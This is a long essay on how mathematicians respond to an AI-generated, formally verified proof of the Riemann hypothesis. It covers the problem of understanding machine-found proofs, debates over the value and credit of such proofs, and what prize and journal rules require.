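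AI tools evidently helped to produce a detailed guide very quickly, but the speed is also a reason for caution. A fluent account can contain mistakes that readers won't notice unless they already understand the proof. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found "some tremendous ideas" in the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October but called the papers "atrociously written". If experts struggled with those papers, they will probably struggle with a much longer one also written by AI.

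*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is a more encouraging example of AI-written explanation. Dunn asked the model Fable 5.2 to explain the hypothesis with interactive pictures. One picture shows each term of the zeta function as an arrow and lays the arrows tip to tail, so the reader can see where the sum ends up. The real part of s controls how long the arrows are, and the imaginary part controls how far each one turns. The explanation is clear, but people have explained the zeta function well for more than a century. The model could draw on their work, and a reader can compare its pictures with any textbook, whereas no one has yet written a textbook on chains of theta lifts.

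The Lean proof can partly replace the textbook. If an AI-written guide states a lemma, a reader can look for the corresponding lemma in the code and see exactly what it assumes. The atlas makes this easier by linking each step to its source. A match shows that the lemma is true, though the reader still has to judge whether the guide gives a good reason for it.

People are also explaining the proof to each other in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne speak. Thurston thought mathematicians communicated much better in conversation than in papers. An audience of number theorists can ask what a step is for, and the answer may be useful even if it is "we don't know yet".

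### AI results that people understood quickly

Some of the other AI results of 2026, such as the one on the unit distance problem, took much less work to understand. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid works well if you choose the right scale. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. If you shrink the grid until that distance is 1, you get nearly 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

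OpenAI's model showed that some arrangements do better. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. They had specific claims to check, because the disproof had to show that better arrangements exist and that they contain enough pairs.

The Jacobian conjecture had an even more convenient kind of disproof. It concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas near each point, and for this map it is always 1. You can undo the map with another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The conjecture was that you can always undo a polynomial map with another one when its determinant is a nonzero constant.

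By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check it, you multiply out the determinant and find two different points that the map sends to the same place. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A student could therefore read the whole short disproof, be certain that it works, and still wonder how anyone would think of it. Digesting the disproof meant answering that question.

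In October, OpenAI published a faster method of matrix multiplication. The usual method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, and decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37. OpenAI's method takes about n^2.25. Andreas Maier reported in November that outside researchers had re-proved the result. This is better evidence of understanding than a successful check, because someone who can prove a theorem again has usually worked out which parts of the argument matter.

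Each of these three results centres on something people can examine, either an arrangement of points, a map or a method of calculation. A proof of RH has to show that something does not exist, namely a zero away from the line. Proofs of this kind can be perfectly clear, as the domino puzzle shows, but they don't give readers an example to start from. So the fact that people understood the other results quickly is only a modest reason to expect the same for RH.

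### A long proof by a human author

People were also trying to read a new human-written proof of GRH. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, describing it as "all human, with no AI". Conrad had been reading it for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to improve the writing before anyone announced the result.

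The draft is 940 pages long. About eight hours after he posted it, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. Such reports aren't conclusive. Calegari, who had his own doubts about the draft, warned that ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. But according to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself has said the manuscript is far from ready.

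Unlike readers of Alpöge's proof, readers of Masullo's draft can ask its author what each part is meant to do. But they take a bigger risk, because they might spend a year on an argument that turns out to be wrong, while someone who studies the Lean proof of RH can be confident that there is a correct argument to find. Still, if Masullo's ideas can be made to work, they might explain GRH better than the proof that came first.

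### What Scholze learned from a formal proof

Formalizing a proof can also help people understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. It concerns "liquid" vector spaces, which are part of an attempt to bring the methods of algebra into analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits. Scholze thought the proof was right but wasn't completely sure. A team led by Johan Commelin took on the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They formalized the most difficult part in Lean within about six months and finished the rest in July 2022.

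In June 2021 Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why his own argument worked, and in particular why he needed to replace the real numbers with a more complicated number system. The formal proof required a good deal of convex geometry. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and problems about convex shapes are usually easier. While the volunteers worked on this part, Scholze realized that his proof turned a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the whole numbers. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace one of the proof's main technical tools.

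This is an encouraging example, but people wrote that formal proof. They had to decide how to divide the argument into lemmas and what each lemma needed, and they could ask Scholze when they got stuck. Claude made most of those decisions for RH. Sernau and his colleagues may have learned something similar as they rewrote the proof, depending on how much of the work they left to Claude. If AI systems do all the formalizing, mathematicians will get the certificates faster but may miss the discoveries people make by doing it themselves.

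### Must a theorem have an explanation?

People may look for a short, clear proof of the Riemann hypothesis and fail, either because they haven't looked hard enough or because there isn't one. Nothing in logic guarantees that every theorem has such a proof, and a theorem that takes one line to state may have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime.

Suppose a computable rule took the length of any statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. You could then write a program that determines whether any other program eventually stops. Given a program P, your program would use the rule to find the limit for the statement "P stops". There are only finitely many texts up to that length, so it could check whether any of them is a proof.

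If you found a proof, you would know that P stops, assuming that your axioms don't prove false statements of this kind. If you found none, you would know that P never stops. This is because any program that stops has a proof that it does, which you can write by listing each step it takes, and by the rule at least one such proof would be within the limit. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine for every P whether it stops, so the rule can't exist.

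However generous a limit you set on the length of a proof relative to the length of its statement, some theorem has no proof within that limit. Even if you allowed 10^100 pages for a statement of 100 symbols, and correspondingly more for longer statements, some theorems would need longer proofs.

We cannot tell from the argument which theorems these are, and RH is clearly not an extreme case. Its shortest proof takes at most 76,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and probably far fewer, since Sernau's team spent only a few days on theirs. The argument also concerns only length, and a short proof can still explain little, as the school algebra for sums of two squares does.

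Alpöge has a more specific reason to expect an explanation. André Weil proved RH for curves over finite fields in the 1940s, long before Stepanov's argument. In the modern version of Weil's approach, the zeros come from how raising coordinates to a power acts on the curve's first cohomology group, H¹. The geometry of the curve then forces the zeros onto the right line. 自由時報 reports that Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack a suitable H¹ for ordinary numbers and their extensions, and that RH should have a fairly short proof. He suggests that if people run into real difficulty, the existing framework of mathematics may be incomplete.

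If he is right, the current proof may not contain the explanation mathematicians most want. That proof derives from Stepanov's way of counting roots, which works for curves without using H¹. Mathematicians could understand every step in Claude's chain of theta lifts and still not know what the missing object is.

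## What do mathematicians now say such a theorem is worth?

If a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH) exists, as Alpöge believes, mathematicians may wait years for it. They already disagree about what the theorem is worth until then. The argument began before Alpöge's announcement, during a summer and autumn when AI systems solved one well-known problem after another.

### The Fields medallists' objection

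In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 included Tao, Peter Scholze and Pierre Deligne. It appeared about a week after an AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems, as Howlett (2026) noted in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

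The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. In the past, they argue, solving a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that wants to show what its model can do doesn't need this later work, and it can announce another solution before anyone has absorbed the last one.

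They also fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground". Supervisors often give students a problem mainly for the skills they will develop by working on it. Although Gowers, a Fields medallist, refused to sign the letter, he gives a good example of this from his own childhood in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026).

When he was about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which states that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. As far as he can reconstruct it, he began with the gaps between neighbouring cubes and tried to see why none of them is a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found by experiment that taking gaps repeatedly in this way, starting from the nth powers, always leads to a constant,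 n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He never proved the theorem, but when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them much better for having played with them.

Gowers did not know that Euler had dealt with the cubes more than 200 years earlier. A solved problem can evidently teach someone as much as an open one, so an AI solution doesn't destroy a problem's value as an exercise. But it may destroy the motivation to work on it, because an 11-year-old who hopes to be the first to prove something will probably try harder than one who knows the answer is already online.

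Gowers did not sign the declaration, because he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. He worried that the declaration implied that the first group, which includes many good mathematicians, had the wrong temperament. This is a fair reply to the claim about what mathematics is for, but it does not address the prediction of harm, and Gowers agrees that there is a crisis.

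Another critic, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, wrote one of the pieces in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed with the declaration's signatories, who numbered more than 7,200 within five days, that understanding matters most. But universities and journals had spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced, and he found it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being extraordinarily good at what it rewards.

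### The Association for Human Mathematics

Some mathematicians are more critical than the medallists, who allow that AI could help people understand more. When OpenAI released its manuscripts in October, the Association for Human Mathematics replied in *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work. OpenAI had cited an advisory group in its own support, but that group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. The association called the release "a demonstration of power" and denied that it advanced mathematics.

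That denial is hard to reconcile with Kim's experience, since one of the manuscripts made his research easier. It makes more sense if "advance" means an advance in understanding, the sense the association uses in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The association argues there that RH was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, a view close to Thurston's and Rav's. In its opinion, Alpöge's proof draws on more than a century of that work without advancing understanding in the same way.

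The association's weakest point was that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". It wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result, and few long proofs of any kind would meet that standard. Its complaint about responsibility is stronger. A mathematician who writes an ordinary paper can answer questions about it, say where the ideas came from and explain what a puzzling step is for. Alpöge admits that he can't do this for large parts of his proof, and a proof checker can't do it at all.

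### A growing literature with fewer readers

Gowers worries most about the people who understand mathematics, more than about the loss of authors' rights. In June, a working group that included Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and Alain Chavarri Villarello had published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which sets out the profession's values and gives advice on how to protect them. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers described his worry and explained why he had not signed that declaration either.

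He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He then imagines that AI instead takes away people's reasons for spending years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature would be far larger, but almost all of it would be like today's forgotten areas, which exist only in old papers that nobody reads.

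The loss in this story is gradual and no single theorem causes it, so it is hard to test against the RH proof. That proof has so far attracted interest, including from the hundreds who attended Jack Thorne's lecture. But they could follow it because they had trained for years before AI could do such work, and Gowers is asking whether the next generation will train in the same way. The classification of finite simple groups shows that the danger exists even without AI, since its remaining experts are growing old.

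In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, faults how the profession rewards work. He takes up Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, but notes that mathematicians get jobs for proving hard theorems. He adds that definitions bring no reward and that expository writing counts against its author, and he quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

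His own career is his main example. He ranks a theorem from a paper he never submitted to a journal as his second-best result. Its proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a language in which it was easy to state. He then used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture in his field, which made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

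According to Bessis, this arrangement worked because proving theorems and developing ideas nearly always went together. Ideas are hard to judge, but a proof of a famous conjecture was good evidence that its author had some. Such proofs also gave committees a fairly objective way to compare people and made favouritism harder. With AI, a company can now produce the theorem without anyone having acquired the ideas.

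Bessis thinks intelligibility also has practical benefits. Published papers contain many mistakes, but others can usually repair them because the arguments mean something to their authors. He quotes Daniel Litt's assessment of AI answers to ten research questions that a team of mathematicians set in February 2026. Litt found even the correct answers badly written, and noticed that human authors often invented useful new concepts while the models "just plow ahead". Part of this criticism is already out of date, since Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts in the RH proof, but Calegari's complaints about OpenAI's October papers suggest that the writing has improved less than the ideas.

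### Reasons to welcome the answers

Other mathematicians think that understanding will follow if people let it. Timothy Nguyen, who wrote the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, is a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that the medallists criticize. He still agrees with them that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. He adds that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed repeatedly, from geometric constructions to symbols and then to computer proofs. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, but Nguyen thinks this could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

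The unit distance problem supports his view. A week after OpenAI published its disproof, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The AI's solution gave people a new method, as the medallists say a good solution should. Nobody has yet taken a method from the RH proof so easily, and Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

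Some researchers already find that AI leaves them more time for ideas. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, wrote on X that in one day with GPT-5.5 Pro he had done routine work that would once have taken weeks. He compared his new role to conducting an orchestra after years of also playing every instrument. A team at Carnegie Mellon University combined AI-written code, SAT solvers and formal checking to settle a problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that any large enough structure must contain. The team wrote that mathematics was entering the "golden age" that Gowers had predicted in 2000, in which computers would do the boring parts.

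Gowers had also predicted that the golden age would be short, because computers would go on to transform research completely. Saha has the expertise to direct the AI he works with, so his experience is good evidence that AI helps experts. But we can't infer from it whether people will still become experts once AI can do the work they used to learn from.

The economist Joshua Gans compares the medallists' worry to the loss of browsing in libraries. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) recalls going to the shelves for one book and finding a more interesting one beside it. Online search ended that, though libraries tried for a time to imitate it with a "look around" feature. Gans hasn't set foot in a library for decades. The comparison suggests that people can give up a treasured way of discovering things without missing it much. But people who stop browsing never learn which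 books they would have found, so not missing it is poor evidence that they lost nothing.

### When the AI understands and people do not

Nguyen goes further than most of the optimists when he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". People use many things in the natural world without fully understanding them. If mathematical truths exist whether or not anyone grasps them, he argues, people should welcome a machine that finds and confirms useful ones. He compares mathematics with navigation, where finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem and now anyone with a satellite receiver can do it without expertise.

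The comparison fits black-box use well. A captain wants to know where the ship is, and a programmer who uses Miller's test wants to know whether a number is prime. It fits less well for people like Caraiani, who want to know why a theorem is true. Also, engineers can explain satellite navigation even if most sailors can't, whereas no one can currently explain RH.

An AI might understand a proof that no person does. It could then explain the proof to people, or it could use and extend the proof while people just accepted the results. These possibilities raise different problems.

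In his thoughts on Leiden, Gowers imagines that AI has solved a great many problems, that formal checks have removed all doubt about the solutions, and that a language model can explain each one in as much detail as anyone wants. He asks whether mathematicians should resist this future. He doubts that the pleasure of a tiny fraction of humanity is a good reason to get answers more slowly, though the change would take much of the fun out of the subject and he would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for 40 years.

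Gowers considers the loss of mathematics as a shared activity more serious. If an AI wrote everyone a textbook suited to their tastes, two people might have no mathematics in common to talk about. An AI could teach many people the same topics, but he notes that a system capable of such social engineering would raise safety problems. People would still understand mathematics in this future, so the medallists' complaints would have less force than they do now.

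In the second future, people would not understand it. The Leiden Declaration's practical argument against this is that expert knowledge is essential for using mathematics effectively and for asking significant new questions. That is true today, but it depends on AI's current limits. Axiom's extension of the RH techniques to totally real number fields suggests that those limits may not last. Doğan similarly asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain limited in some deeper way.

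Two other objections would still apply even if AI could do all of it. The Association for Human Mathematics objects to research that depends on machines controlled by AI companies. People who could not judge the mathematics themselves would also have little say over which problems the machines worked on or who could use the results. Publishing proofs in Lean reduces this dependence because any capable model can then study them, but people would still need a model to do so.

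The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire makes the other objection, which even perfect explanations would not answer: he wants people to create mathematics as well as understand it. The Decoder quotes him as saying that creating mathematics is one way people have encountered the divine. He imagines a writer in a library that already contains every possible masterpiece, where a librarian finishes each story the writer starts, in a million variations. Someone who doesn't share his sense of the sacred may not be persuaded, though many mathematicians would probably recognize the feeling. Gowers twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve, at the first attempt, a problem he had thought hard about. He found this unpleasant but was also quite pleased to see the problems solved.

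### Who gets credit for explaining a proved theorem?

If people are to explain these proofs, somebody has to spend years doing it, and Bessis doubts that the present system encourages this. He once announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk. He had already left academia and never wrote out a proof. He hoped that a young mathematician would one day do so, but he now believes that he had "killed the incentive" by claiming the result. Anyone who wrote up the proof would be working on a theorem already credited to him.

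An AI proof could have this effect on a much larger scale. Gowers proposes that if Person A gets a language model to solve an important problem, and Person B figures out how the solution works and explains it to everyone else, Person B should get most of the credit. He expects people to be grateful to Person B much as readers already are to the author of a beautiful textbook. Collas thinks such a change in credit is overdue, because the field rewarded theorems as if they were its real product long before anyone trained an AI model.

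Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is a partial precedent. He posted it in 2002 and 2003 in papers that left out many details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott wrote long notes on the argument, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book about it. Their colleagues admired this work, though the million-dollar prize was offered only to Perelman. But the explainers were also checking whether the proof was right, which everyone badly wanted to know. Lean has already verified the proof of RH, so anyone who explains it will contribute only understanding.

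RH probably won't be neglected, because it is famous and plenty of people have already volunteered to work on it. The less famous results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are a better test of whether mathematicians value explanations. A young mathematician who spends a year explaining one of these results may have little to show a hiring committee, and the committee will find a good explanation harder to assess than a new theorem. Tao expects "proof overload", in which results arrive faster than people can digest them. That should make good explanations scarcer and more valuable, but universities will have to change how they hire before anyone can make a career of writing them.

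Mathematicians may not be needed to explain theorems for much longer. Gowers asks why a future version of ChatGPT shouldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader. If it can, universities won't need to pay people to explain theorems, though they might still want to pay people to learn them.

### What prizes and journals require

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to RH, and it must now decide whether Alpöge's proof earns the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 4 December 2026, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. The update did not question the formal proof, but it said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and that the institute would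 watch closely.

The institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained that their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still hold. For RH, acceptance came from a program before anyone understood the proof. If general acceptance is enough, the proof may already have it. If acceptance has to come from understanding, the prize must wait for an explanation, and the institute will have to consider whether the people who provide it deserve a share. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson: "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided."

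Journals face the same choice with less money at stake. The Leiden Declaration says that many already ask authors to disclose their use of AI, and it calls on professional organizations to go further. It suggests they might require a human description of the central arguments in any result that an automated tool has found, along with formal verification where appropriate. It also says that only humans should take credit and responsibility, and that mathematicians should continue to publish in peer-reviewed venues.

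By these standards, Alpöge's release does very well on verification and badly on nearly everything else. Axiom's results reached journals with explanations by mathematicians, so asking for a human description is practical. The declaration advises mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values is worth a delay in getting results. This is unusually direct in acknowledging that understanding can take extra time, and the delay would be a serious problem for anyone who needed the theorem now.

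None of this is binding, but the International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, said that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour". Scholze called it "a wonderful declaration" (Leiden University, 2026). Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, shares most of its values but thinks the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to advance those values. A human description serves understanding directly, whereas a rule about whose name appears on a paper may not. Gowers doubts the rule about names for a similar reason. He thinks it was right that nobody credited the unit distance solution to a human, even though people did a wonderful job of explaining it.

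### Disagreements about facts and about values

Suppose someone publishes a clear 50-page proof of RH in 2028, based on Claude's. The medallists would have less reason to complain about this theorem, because the old path from solution to textbook would have worked. The Clay Institute could award its prize with few qualms. Bessis would want to know whether the author got a job. The Association for Human Mathematics would presumably still object, because an AI company would have chosen the problem and owned the machine that solved it.

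If nobody has explained the proof by 2050 but number theorists use the theorem every day, Nguyen could still call it a gain, because people would know something true and useful. Hampshire and the medallists would see a loss, and the medallists could point to RH as a solution that had brought no insight.

People who agree about values can therefore disagree about RH because they expect different outcomes. Nguyen and the medallists both say that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. They differ mainly over whether AI will produce more understanding or crowd it out, and evidence can help to settle that. In five years we should be able to count how many of OpenAI's manuscripts have clear accounts that people use, and check whether as many students still start doctorates. So far there are only a few encouraging cases, nearly all of them famous, and they are weak evidence about the rest.

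No such count would settle where mathematicians should fall on Gowers's spectrum. One who mainly wants answers and one who mainly wants reasons could agree on every fact about the RH proof and still value it differently. They could also agree on the facts but disagree about whether understanding has to be human. Someone who wants understanding for the sake of new theorems or better technology should be content if an AI has it, but someone who thinks that understanding the world is part of a good human life will not be, however well the AI explains the proof to other machines.
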